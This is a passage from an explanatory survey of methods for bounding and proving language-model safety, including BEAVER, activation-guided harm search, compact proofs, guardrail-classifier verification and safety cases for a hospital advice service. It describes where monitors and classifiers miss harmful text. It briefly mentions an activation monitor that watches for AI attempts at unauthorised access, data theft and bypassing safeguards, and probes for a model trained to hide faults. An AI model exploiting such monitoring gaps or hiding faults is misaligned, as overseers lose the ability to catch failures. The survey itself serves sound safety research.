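*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) implements this idea as a working verifier. It bounds the probability that an answer satisfies a property, and subtracting those bounds from one gives bounds on the probability of a violation.

BEAVER keeps two data structures. The token trie stores the part of the tree explored so far, with the probability of each beginning. The frontier is the set of the trie's leaves, which are the complete answers and the beginnings that BEAVER could still extend. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If that leaf is a complete answer, the judge labels it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once (a forward pass) to get the probabilities of the next token, and adds the new beginnings to the trie.

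The paper illustrates this with a toy model that answers a request to list files by writing a shell command. The property forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or open the password file. The first forward pass gives the listing command a probability of 0.60, the delete command 0.12 and the permission command 0.05. The delete and permission commands violate the property, so the probability of a violation is at least 0.17. After four more passes, BEAVER has found safe complete commands with a total probability of 0.58, so the probability of a violation is between 0.17 and 0.42.

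The bounds never loosen. Extending a beginning divides its probability among the new leaves, so the unresolved total stays the same. When the judge settles a leaf, that leaf's probability is permanently removed from the unresolved total, which raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound. The user can therefore stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, whereas stopping this way would invalidate a Clopper–Pearson interval.

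The order of exploration affects only how fast this happens. A later revision of the paper proves that, among methods of this kind, extending the most probable leaf first minimizes the probability of the most probable unresolved leaf after any number of forward passes. The theorem does not prove that the interval is as narrow as possible. In the toy example, every unresolved leaf has a probability below 0.08, but together they add up to 0.25.

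Storing 150,000 new leaves after every forward pass would take too much computation, so BEAVER drops the least probable ones. It treats their probability as unresolved, which widens the interval slightly but keeps it sound.

### BEAVER against sampling

The first version, from December 2025, tested four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three properties. The models had to solve symbolic mathematics problems correctly, avoid revealing private email addresses from the Enron corpus, and write Rust code without known insecure patterns. The baseline drew complete answers at random and added up the probabilities of the distinct answers it found. Both methods could use 100 forward passes per prompt.

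Suresh and colleagues call a prompt risky if the bounds prove that the model violates the property with a probability above 10%. BEAVER proved this for 66 to 69 of the 100 email prompts, depending on the model, while sampling proved it for 15 to 20. For code, BEAVER found 50 to 86 of 204 prompts risky, and sampling found 0 to 9. In mathematics, BEAVER bounded Qwen2.5-14B's average probability of a correct answer between 39.5% and 43.9%, while sampling bounded it between 35.6% and 70.4%.

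But 100 forward passes are enough to generate only about three answers of 32 tokens, so this was a weak comparison. The revision allows more passes and uses 300 prompts per task. It also replaces Rust with C and C++, and mathematics with toxicity. The table shows its results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A prompt counts as safe if the bounds prove that the probability of a violation is at most about 10%.

| Property | Method | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Forward passes, all prompts |
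|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | BEAVER | 157 | 124 | 19 | 6,000 |
| Email addresses | Sampling | 157 | 119 | 24 | 73,000 |
| Insecure code | BEAVER | 97 | 57 | 146 | 320,000 |
| Insecure code | Sampling | 95 | 29 | 176 | 530,000 |
| Toxicity | BEAVER | 93 | 74 | 133 | 175,000 |
| Toxicity | Sampling | 4 | 64 | 232 | 740,000 |

Sampling with a larger budget found almost all the risky prompts for two of the three properties, but it needed more computation. BEAVER's large advantage on toxicity probably comes from settling whole branches early, whereas the baseline has to collect toxic answers one by one, and each may have a tiny probability.

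A Clopper–Pearson interval would have been harder to beat than this baseline. BEAVER used an average of 1,139 forward passes per code prompt, enough to sample about 36 answers of 32 tokens. If 11 of those were insecure, the lower end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would be about 16%, so sampling would also show that the prompt was risky. In such a case, BEAVER adds certainty, because all 300 of its bounds hold simultaneously, while several of 300 separate 95% confidence intervals could be wrong.

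### Why short answers are easier

A 10% chance of a violation is far too high for the hospital to call safe. To prove that p is below 0.1%, BEAVER would have to leave less than 0.1% of the probability unexplored, and in the experiments on code and toxicity it left far more. For Qwen3-4B on code, Suresh and colleagues first extended every beginning with a probability above 1%, and then every beginning with a probability above 0.01%. The average number of forward passes per prompt rose from 219 to 6,126, but the unexplored share fell only from 39% to 15%.

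The bounds become much looser as answers get longer. If the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9, the most probable answer has a probability of 3.4% at 32 tokens and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at 300 tokens. At 300 tokens, even millions of explored answers would cover almost none of the total probability. Suresh and colleagues limited answers to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for code and toxicity, so their bounds do not cover anything a model might write beyond those limits.

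For very short outputs, however, the tree works better than sampling. The hospital's model might first write a single token that determines whether it answers a question or passes it to a clinician. One forward pass gives the exact probability of each choice. The hospital could compute these probabilities for thousands of questions about infants and find every one that the model has more than a one-in-a-million chance of answering itself.

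For models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, the revision samples 50 chains for each of ten prompts and bounds the probability of a violation in the answer that follows each chain. Each bound is certain for its chain, but conclusions across chains are statistical. In 164 chains, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking drafted code in which the detector found no flaw. In 80 of these cases, the answer still had more than a 10% probability of containing insecure code, a risk that someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed. In the cases the team inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the flaw appears, so the answer did not reverse a safe choice made in the reasoning.

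The bounds also depend on how the hospital runs the model. Raising the temperature setting makes improbable tokens more likely, which changes every probability in the tree. Suresh and colleagues note that the reported probabilities vary slightly between runs of the same model. This variation can matter for a prompt close to the threshold.

Harmful branches can be easy to settle because of the choice of judge. In the toxicity test, an answer counts as toxic if any beginning of it scores at least 0.5 on the Detoxify classifier. Every continuation of a toxic beginning is therefore toxic by definition, even if the full answer quotes an insult in order to reject it.

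### Searching with a direction in the activations

BEAVER checks probable answers first, so it would take a very long time to reach a harmful answer whose probability is one in a million. Nazeri and colleagues search for such answers using the model's activations.

For each prompt, they take 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model. They run both sets through the model under test and subtract the average activations to get a direction v, much as Du and colleagues did for truth. Each beginning y then gets the score

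f(y) = (b/|y| + Σ_l cos(v, h_l(y))) · P(y | x),

where h_l(y) is the activation at layer l, |y| is the number of tokens and P(y | x) is the probability of the beginning. The sum runs over all layers. The constant b gives short beginnings a bonus, so that the search does not abandon them too soon.

The search repeatedly takes the beginning with the highest score and extends it with each of the 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. If the judge labels a new beginning harmful, the search adds its probability to the lower bound and stops exploring that branch. The search uses half of the budget for this and the other half to complete the most promising beginnings by always adding the most likely token.

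The lower bound stays sound even if v has nothing to do with harm, because v only guides the search. The judge classifies each branch as harmful or not, and the model's token probabilities determine how much a harmful branch adds to the bound. If v actually represented a formal tone, the search might use its whole budget without finding a harmful branch and return a lower bound of zero, which would be true but uninformative. This is a much safer use of interpretability than treating a probe reading as evidence, where a misread direction leads to a false conclusion.

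The algorithm as printed needs one correction. Its second half should remove each beginning after counting it as harmful. Without this step, a literal implementation could select the same beginning again and count part of its probability twice, which would make the bound unsound.

A lower bound on p can prove that a risk exists but not that the model is safe. If a search has found harmful branches with a total probability of one in a billion, p could be one in a billion or one in ten, depending on the rest of the tree.

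### What the search found

Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on Microsoft's Phi-4 and two small Llama models, using one harmful request per experiment and several temperatures. Most of the experiments identified harmful outputs with a list of forbidden words. This method also counts a refusal as harmful if it names a forbidden item, just as the hospital's dose filter would count "never take 5,000 mg a day".

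Each run had a budget of 1,000 tokens. The lower bounds ranged from zero to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and many were below 10⁻¹⁴. At the highest bound, sending the request a million times would produce at least one harmful answer on average. A bound of 10⁻¹⁴ proves only a negligible risk. A positive lower bound is also unsurprising, since a model that samples from its full range of tokens gives almost any text some probability.

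In most settings, sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero. But the upper limits reported for those settings imply that the budget allowed only about 11 to 95 complete answers. Where harmful answers were more common, sampling did far better than the search. In two of the experiments at the highest temperature, the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals from sampling had lower ends between 0.06% and 2.7%. The search's proven lower bounds in the same settings were below 10⁻⁸, so it had almost certainly missed nearly all of the harmful answers.

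The team did not run the same search without v, so it is unclear how much the activations helped. Suresh and colleagues made an indirect comparison in their revision by running their own version of the activation-guided search on 50 prompts per task, with about the same budget as BEAVER. The table shows how many prompts each method proved risky.

| Task and model | BEAVER | Sampling | Search with activations |
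|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 8 | 20 |

Exploring by probability alone worked better here, but methods score well on this test by finding at least 10% of the probability, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for rare harms. A fairer test would use prompts where p is known to be very small and compare the search with and without v.

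The harmful answers the search finds may be more useful to a developer than the bounds. In one experiment, the search found a token that the model rarely wrote but that led to harmful answers when it did. Ordinary sampling would almost never have revealed this. Nazeri and colleagues suggest using such examples in further fine-tuning, but did not try it. A developer who did would need to search again afterwards, since fine-tuning could suppress the known branches and leave others untouched.

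### From one prompt to a family of prompts

A bound for one prompt may not hold when the patient changes a word. The hospital would rather have a bound that covers a whole population of questions, which must account for randomness in the prompt as well as in the answer.

The formula for 3,000 harmless answers works here too if each answer comes from a different, independently drawn prompt. The limit of 0.1% then applies to the average of p over the population. The formula fails if the hospital draws 30 prompts and collects 100 answers to each. Suppose the model always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 20. A sample of 30 prompts has a 21% chance of containing none of these. The hospital would then see 3,000 harmless answers and conclude that the rate was below 0.1%, although it was 5%.

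*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such populations. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes stand for things a prompt might mention and whose edges show how they are related. It draws part of the graph at random and inserts it into a text template. The language ensures that the draws are independent, as the Clopper–Pearson interval requires. The user supplies the rule for judging answers.

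For the hospital, the nodes could be cold remedies, their ingredients and groups of patients. The program would pick a remedy that contains paracetamol and a patient group, then write a question about taking both medicines. Someone who noticed that the graph had no infants could add a node for them and rerun the test. A pharmacist could also check the graph without reading the code that queries the model.

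The graph can also describe whole conversations. In an example that Chaudhary and colleagues take from earlier work, each node is a question, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph is a conversation, and the model fails if any of its replies is harmful. A certificate bounds the probability that the model fails on a random path. This bound does not cover an attacker who chooses each question after reading the last reply.

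They found high failure rates in difficult populations of inputs. Qwen-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, had at most a 10% chance of responding safely to driving scenes with a right turn in rainy weather. They used BEAVER to examine each prompt and found, with 95% confidence, that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

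When the two methods are combined, BEAVER's bound for each prompt is certain, but the step from the sampled prompts to the population is statistical. Suresh and colleagues combine them this way in their revision. For toxicity, they built a population of 5,000 prompts from 50 sentence openings, each paired with 100 sets of instructions that encourage offensive language. They sampled 300, and BEAVER proved that 54 were risky for Qwen3-4B. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of such prompts in the population is 14 to 23%.

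The upper end of that interval limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky, and BEAVER left 104 of the 300 undecided. If all of those were risky too, the share of risky prompts could be as high as about 58%. The data therefore support a range of 14 to 58% for that share, and more statistical sampling would not narrow it much unless BEAVER also settled more of the undecided prompts.

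These figures come from prompts that researchers wrote to provoke failures, so they do not measure how often ordinary users would encounter a failure. The hospital could draw its prompts from real patients' questions, which would include spelling mistakes and odd phrasings that no template contains. A random sample would still include few questions about infants who have already had two medicines. The hospital could use a Lumos graph to generate as many of these as it wanted and report their failure rate separately.

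## Proofs built from a model's internal structure

BEAVER computes bounds that are certain, but it runs the model on one prompt at a time, so it can never cover everything a patient might type. A proof about all possible prompts must cover large groups of them at once, which requires some knowledge of how the model works inside.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. A compact proof establishes a lower limit on a network's accuracy over all inputs, with much less computation than running the network on each one. The team tried it on a network small enough that they could also check every input and compare the results.

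### A network that finds the largest number

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest. It is a transformer, like the language models in earlier sections, but has only one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights, about a millionth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points. The average copy answered 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs correctly.

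An attention head takes a weighted average over the tokens in the input. The team examined the weight matrices and found that this head favours large numbers, and that raising a number by one multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4. The network then copies whatever the head attends to. For the input 7, 12, 40, 9, nearly all the attention goes to 40, so the network returns 40.

Each proof has two parts. A program computes a number from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. If the researchers have misunderstood the network's algorithm, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it will still be true.

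### How understanding shortens the proof

The longest proof runs the network on every input. A much shorter one relies on the fact that attention takes an average, so a mixture of distracting numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them would alone. If the network is right on 7, 7, 40, 9, on 12, 12, 40, 9 and on a few similar inputs, it must also be right on 7, 12, 40, 9. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network produces its answer) and one distractor. This needs about four million times less computation. The proven accuracy falls to 95.3%, because any input the program cannot settle counts as an error.

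An even shorter proof also uses the finding that attention grows with the size of the number. It groups all distractors well below the largest number and assumes that each does as much harm as the worst of them. The table shows averages over the 151 networks; v is the number of different tokens.

| Proof | Growth of the cost with v | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | v⁵ | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
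| At most three different numbers | v³ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Distractors grouped | v² | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Distractors grouped, without the "mean+diff" step | v² | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The team tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of which were variants of the proof that groups distractors. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds.

The last row of the table shows that a loose bound can also come from a crude calculation. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to the score and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. A program that finds the worst case for each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, and gets −10. The mean+diff step avoids most of this error by moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before finding the worst case. It doubled the proven accuracy without any new insight into the network.

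Gross and colleagues also report that more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds. Some of their proofs replace the full table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, the preference for larger numbers. On average this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varied between networks. In networks with a higher ratio, the simplified table was closer to the real one, and the proven accuracy tended to be higher for a proof of the same length. The effect was modest even in the group of proofs with the clearest trend, where the ratio explained 41% of the variation in the bound and an increase of 250 in the ratio went with a gain of about five percentage points.

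### Small errors that add up

No explanation accounts for every weight. The unexplained parts look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst effect they could have. Gross and colleagues call these parts structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle to proofs about larger models.

Suppose the right answer leads the next best by 5 points, and each of 20 components adds an unexplained term of plus or minus 0.1 to that lead. At worst, these terms reduce the lead by 2 points, so the proof succeeds. With 100 components, they could reduce it by 10 points, so the proof fails. But if the signs are random, 100 terms usually add up to only about 1 point, so the network would almost always be right.

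The team ran into this problem even in their tiny network, where the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the product caused only a small error. But simplifying each matrix separately and assuming the worst about how the errors combine gave an error limit orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the resulting accuracy bound worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out, and suggest that future work could settle for guarantees about typical cases. A hospital might accept such guarantees for ordinary questions, but an attacker would look for the rare prompts on which the errors add up instead of cancelling.

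### From permutations to short stories

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs to choose between explanations of how a network works. They trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that combined parts of both.

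The proof starts with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The program computes how far the right answer leads in the ideal network and the maximum difference between the real network's scores and the ideal ones. The real network must be right wherever the lead is larger than that maximum difference. Because the task is symmetric, a single run is enough to check the ideal network.

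The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. For roughly half of the networks, it proved nothing. The team inspected these failures and found that many of the networks did not work as the explanation described. They also built a proof from one of the earlier explanations, which gave a bound of zero for every network.

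This is a stricter test than the usual one, which is to change activations and watch the output. Wu and colleagues tried such interventions on a network that the earlier explanation could not describe, and the results still supported the explanation. But they accept that a bound of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the researchers may have turned it into a proof poorly.

The network in the original study had no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the kind of layer in which large models do much of their computing. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, dealt with one in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They found that the neurons together approximate an integral over a full circle:

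∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is a frequency. The result is largest when c is the right answer. Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, so the widths of the rectangles give an upper limit on the error without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues counted a limit as meaningful if it was smaller than the integral, a much weaker standard than proving that the answers are right.

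*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) called compact proofs a "gold standard" for judging explanations. Jaburi had worked on the permutation study, so this is not an outside view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. One idea they cite, from work then in preparation, is to fine-tune a network until it matches its explanation, which would shrink the unexplained parts that make the bounds loose.

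Another obstacle is that researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features for many layers. The proof follows the gap between the model's real activations and the crosscoder's version of them from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error,

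where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of one layer.

The study used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, and obtained meaningful bounds only within individual MLP layers. Much of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained the crosscoder to let one feature dominate at each neuron. In one layer, keeping only the dominant feature preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the explanation simpler, but the bound for the whole model remains uninformative.

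Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something different, namely how closely an interpretability tool matches the model. For a sparse autoencoder, they look for the smallest δ such that

|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every activation h in a region,

where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The region surrounds the activations that a sentence produces when synonyms replace some of its words. A verifier proves an upper limit on the smallest δ, and a search for bad cases supplies a lower one. They report such limits for every layer of GPT-2 and extend the method to models as large as Llama 3.2 1B.

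The results give reason for caution when auditing a model by reading its features. GPT-2's autoencoders became less accurate in later layers, and the search confirmed that loose bounds were not the only cause. In the worst layer, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest features in place. Retraining one autoencoder for the worst case lowered the proven error limit by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee only two or three of the 20 features. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21% of the one-word replacements.

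Each of these proofs also covers only one layer. To connect them, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every output one block can produce falls inside the region they verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, that region was about five times too small.

None of these studies proves anything about how a whole language model behaves, let alone a fine-tuned chat model. Model size is one obstacle, and checking the output is another. A program can easily check whether 40 is the largest of four numbers, but if a neural network has to classify advice as harmful or harmless, the proof would have to cover that network's internals too.

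### Verifying only the last step of a guardrail

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply proofs to a model with 8 billion parameters by proving a property of only its last step. They study guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that score a text for harm and block it if the score is above a threshold. A hospital might use one to screen questions and answers. The team fine-tuned three classifiers, based on BERT (an older Google language model), GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

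In each classifier, a transformer turns the text into an activation h, and the last step computes the score

f(h) = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned weights and σ is the logistic function. To define harm, the team ran 10,000 toxic examples from a public dataset, ToxiGen, through each transformer and drew a box around the resulting activations. If the score is above the threshold everywhere in the box, the classifier would block any text whose activation falls inside it.

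The lowest score in the box can be calculated exactly, without trying every point. Since σ always rises with its input, the score is lowest where w · h + b is lowest. Each coordinate contributes separately to this sum, so the worst point takes the lower end of coordinate i if wᵢ is positive and the upper end if it is negative. Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. The lowest value of the sum is 2 · 1 − 1 · 1 = 1, so the lowest score is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The box passes with a threshold of 0.5 but fails with 0.8.

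To keep the box tight, the team aligned it with the main directions of the data, which does not affect the scores. They also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of examples.

### Holes and coverage

All three classifiers failed the test in every configuration. In each case, the boxes contained at least one point that the classifier would let through, which the paper calls a safety hole.

This result was inevitable for the single large boxes because each contains all 10,000 toxic examples, and the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below every threshold in the study. Running the classifiers on the examples reveals the same failures. Kezins and colleagues mention these scores as evidence that the holes are real. The scores do show that the classifiers miss some toxic text, but the worst point of a box is a corner that may not correspond to any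 text. Boxes drawn only around examples that the classifier correctly blocks would show whether the method can find new failures.

Whether some of the misses count as errors also depends on what the classifier is supposed to judge. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt lists insulting claims about women, and the reply is harmless chatter about news articles. A hospital that screens whole conversations would want to block this exchange, but one that screens only the model's replies would not.

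The team also described the toxic activations with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, which allow a partial guarantee. If h follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then w · h + b is normally distributed with mean w · μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The probability of a score above the threshold τ is

1 − Φ((σ⁻¹(τ) − w · μ − b) / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ⁻¹ turns a score back into the value before the logistic function. With several Gaussians, the result is a weighted average. The paper calls this the certified coverage.

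The table compares it with an ordinary test on 100 toxic and 100 harmless examples. The counts follow from the precision and recall that Kezins and colleagues report. The higher threshold gives the best balance between misses and false alarms, and the lower threshold is the minimum score among the toxic examples in the test. The two thresholds are the same for Llama.

| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic examples caught | Harmless examples flagged | Certified coverage |
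|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |

At the balanced thresholds, GPT-2 has the highest coverage, even though it performed worst on the ordinary test. BERT has full coverage at the lower threshold, but this doesn't justify choosing it because that setting would block 59% of harmless texts.

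The coverage figures are also hard to reconcile with the number of toxic examples caught. If BERT really caught 55% of toxic texts like those in ToxiGen, catching 86 out of 100 would be practically impossible. Llama caught all 100, but its coverage is only 80%. The most likely explanation is that the Gaussians fit the activations poorly. For Llama, the team had to ignore correlations between coordinates, which they acknowledge may distort the spread.

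A hospital could avoid this problem by calculating the share of the 10,000 examples that score above the threshold. A Clopper–Pearson interval around that share would extend at most about one percentage point on either side and would apply to real texts from the same source.

### What remains unproved between text and activations

The exact check covers activations, but the hospital wants to know about texts. The proof doesn't cover the transformer that turns texts into activations, so it can't guarantee that a harmful text's activations will fall inside the box. In a test with 100 new toxic examples, the single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of them, and the one for Llama only 23%.

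Kezins and colleagues conclude that Llama spreads its representation of harm over a much larger area than GPT-2 does. A good part of the difference is probably due to the number of coordinates, since GPT-2's activations have 768 and Llama's have 4,096. On any one coordinate, a new example has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 examples used to draw the box. If the coordinates were independent, about 14% of new examples would fall outside GPT-2's box and 56% outside Llama's, even if harm were equally concentrated in both models.

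Even if a box passed the check, the hospital would learn little about a particular text. It has to run the transformer to find out whether the text falls inside the box, and computing the actual score then takes almost no extra work. The proof would become useful if someone could show that a whole set of texts, such as every rewording of a dangerous request, falls inside the box without running the transformer on each one. That requires carrying bounds through all the transformer's layers. Kezins and colleagues avoided this because such bounds become too loose in deep networks, and Ladner and Althoff have not yet managed it for GPT-2.

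Going from activations back to text is equally hard. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a hole into a prompt, so a developer cannot tell whether the hole is a real weakness or a set of activations that no text produces. The developer also cannot use it as a new example for fine-tuning.

The boxes also represent only the kind of harm in the examples, which is toxic language. The paper lists self-harm, privacy violations and weapons of mass destruction among the subjects it does not cover. A politely worded answer that recommends twice the safe dose of paracetamol is not toxic in this sense, so a classifier could pass the check perfectly and still fail to flag it.

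## Safety cases and audits: from technical evidence to a decision to deploy

A proof about a dose filter, a limit on a failure rate and an experiment on activations each concern a different part of the hospital's service. A safety case explains how they fit together and what they leave out, which the hospital needs to know before it opens the service. It divides the claim that the service is safe enough into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and argues that the evidence supports it.

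*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them.

The argument is the easiest part to leave out. "Pharmacists found no dangerous advice in 3,000 answers" is evidence, and "dangerous advice will be rare this winter" is a claim. To connect them, the hospital has to explain why the test questions resemble the ones patients will ask in winter, why pharmacists would have noticed dangerous advice, and why the model will be the same one they tested. Without that explanation, a reviewer cannot tell which assumption to challenge. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI developers because it goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

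### A safety case for the patient-information service

Safety engineers begin with hazards. The hospital's main hazard is that the service tells a patient that a dose or a combination of medicines is safe when it isn't. The hospital can remove some hazards, for example by passing every question about an infant to a clinician. For the rest, it has to make harm less likely or less severe. Its top-level claim might be that dangerous answers to adults' questions about non-prescription medicines are rare enough, and staff catch them soon enough, to justify opening the service. The table shows how the hospital could support this claim.

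| Claim | Evidence | What the argument must add |
|---|---|---|
| No patient sees a daily paracetamol dose above 4,000 mg written in figures | Formal proof about the filter | Every answer passes through this exact filter |
| Other dangerous answers are rare | Statistical bound from answers that pharmacists labelled | The test questions resemble real ones, and pharmacists recognise dangerous advice |
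| The model connects a cold remedy with its ingredients | Experiments that change activations or swap brand names | The same mechanism works for remedies outside the test |
| Training did not teach the model to hide a known fault | Reading from a probe that the developer kept out of training | The probe would still respond if the fault were there |
| Staff will notice new kinds of failure and stop the service | Monitoring records and rehearsals | They can act before many patients get the same advice |

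The statistical bound is the only number for the service as a whole. The proof rules out one narrow kind of failure. The experiment on activations gives no failure rate, but it affects how far the hospital can trust the measured rate outside the sample. For example, a new cold remedy might come on the market after the test. A model that works from a remedy's ingredients will probably handle the new product once the hospital supplies its ingredient list, but if the model has memorised warnings for particular brands, the hospital can learn little from the test results about how it will handle this one.

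Developers can also use a model's internals to detect problems while it is running. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which classifiers read the activations at every token the model writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

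An alarm can be useful at a lower detection rate than a test that clears a model for release. If a probe for excessive doses catches half of the dangerous answers that get past the filter, the hospital can halve the remaining risk by sending those answers to a pharmacist. But if the hospital used the same probe to declare answers safe, it would wrongly clear half of the dangerous ones.

### What a failure rate below 0.1% allows

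Suppose pharmacists label a model's answers to 3,000 independently drawn questions and find none of them dangerous. The failure rate is then below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 dangerous answers in a million.

The pharmacists will also miss some. If they overlook a fifth of dangerous answers and raise no false alarms, the limit on the real number is

1,000,000 × 0.001 / 0.8 = 1,250.

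The hospital would have to measure how many dangerous answers the pharmacists miss. It could mix 100 known dangerous answers in with the others and count how many the pharmacists flag. If they flag 80, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for their detection rate runs from 71% to 87%. If the true rate is 71%, the limit rises to about 1,410 dangerous answers in a million. Because either estimate could be wrong, the hospital can be at least 92.5% confident in the combined limit, rather than 95%. If the planted answers are more obviously wrong than the model's own mistakes, this limit is too low.

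The test cannot rule out these figures, but the real number may be much smaller. A model that gives one dangerous answer in 100,000 would almost always pass the same test and would give only about ten dangerous answers in a million. To show that a model is this safe when the labelling misses a fifth of failures, the hospital would need about 374,000 answers with no detected failure. At a minute each, checking them would take a pharmacist more than 6,000 hours.

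Subtracting the failures that the dose filter prevents is correct only if the pharmacists labelled answers from before the filter. If the filter was running during the test, the measured rate already includes its effect, and subtracting those failures would count the same protection twice. The proof still helps in that case, because it shows that this part of the protection will not fail on questions outside the sample.

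No calculation can settle whether 1,250 is acceptable. British safety regulation uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which Feakins and colleagues recommend to AI developers. Whoever is responsible for the risk must keep reducing it until the money, time and effort needed to go further are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose people on blood thinners ask 2% of the questions but receive half of the dangerous answers. Referring these people to a clinician would halve the risk but add 20,000 consultations per million questions. The hospital would have to make that change or explain in the safety case why the extra consultations would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

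### How the claim goes out of date

The failure rate can rise without any change to the model if the mix of questions changes. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice on 5% of questions about combining two medicines and 0.05% of all others. If questions about combinations make up 1% of the total, the overall failure rate is about 0.1%. If their share rises to 5% in the cold season, the overall rate rises to about 0.3%. The hospital can guard against this by setting a separate failure-rate limit for each type of question and tracking how often patients ask each type.

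The specification can also be wrong. A limit of 4,000 mg a day is too high for some patients, such as those with severe liver disease. The filter would allow a daily dose of 3,500 mg for these patients, and the proof would still be correct. Only someone who knows the medicine can find this mistake, so the safety case should name the pharmacist who approved the rule and specify when to review it.

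Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The proof about the filter survives, because it makes no assumption about the text that reaches the filter. The statistical bound applies only to the old weights. A developer might reply that the new model has hardly moved, because its KL divergence from the old one is small. But if the old failure rate is p and the new one is q, that divergence guarantees only that

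q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π_new ‖ π_old).

If the old rate is 0.1% and the divergence is 0.02, which is small for fine-tuning, the inequality allows the new rate to reach about 1.2%, twelve times the old one. To guarantee that the rate no more than doubles, the developer would have to keep the divergence below about 0.0004. These figures describe the worst case, in which fine-tuning changes the model mainly by making dangerous answers more common. Most fine-tuning will do much less damage, but the hospital can't tell whether that is true here without another test.

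The hospital can save some effort by keeping a large pool of unused questions for testing updates. It should also repeat the experiments on activations after each update.

### Is it still the audited model?

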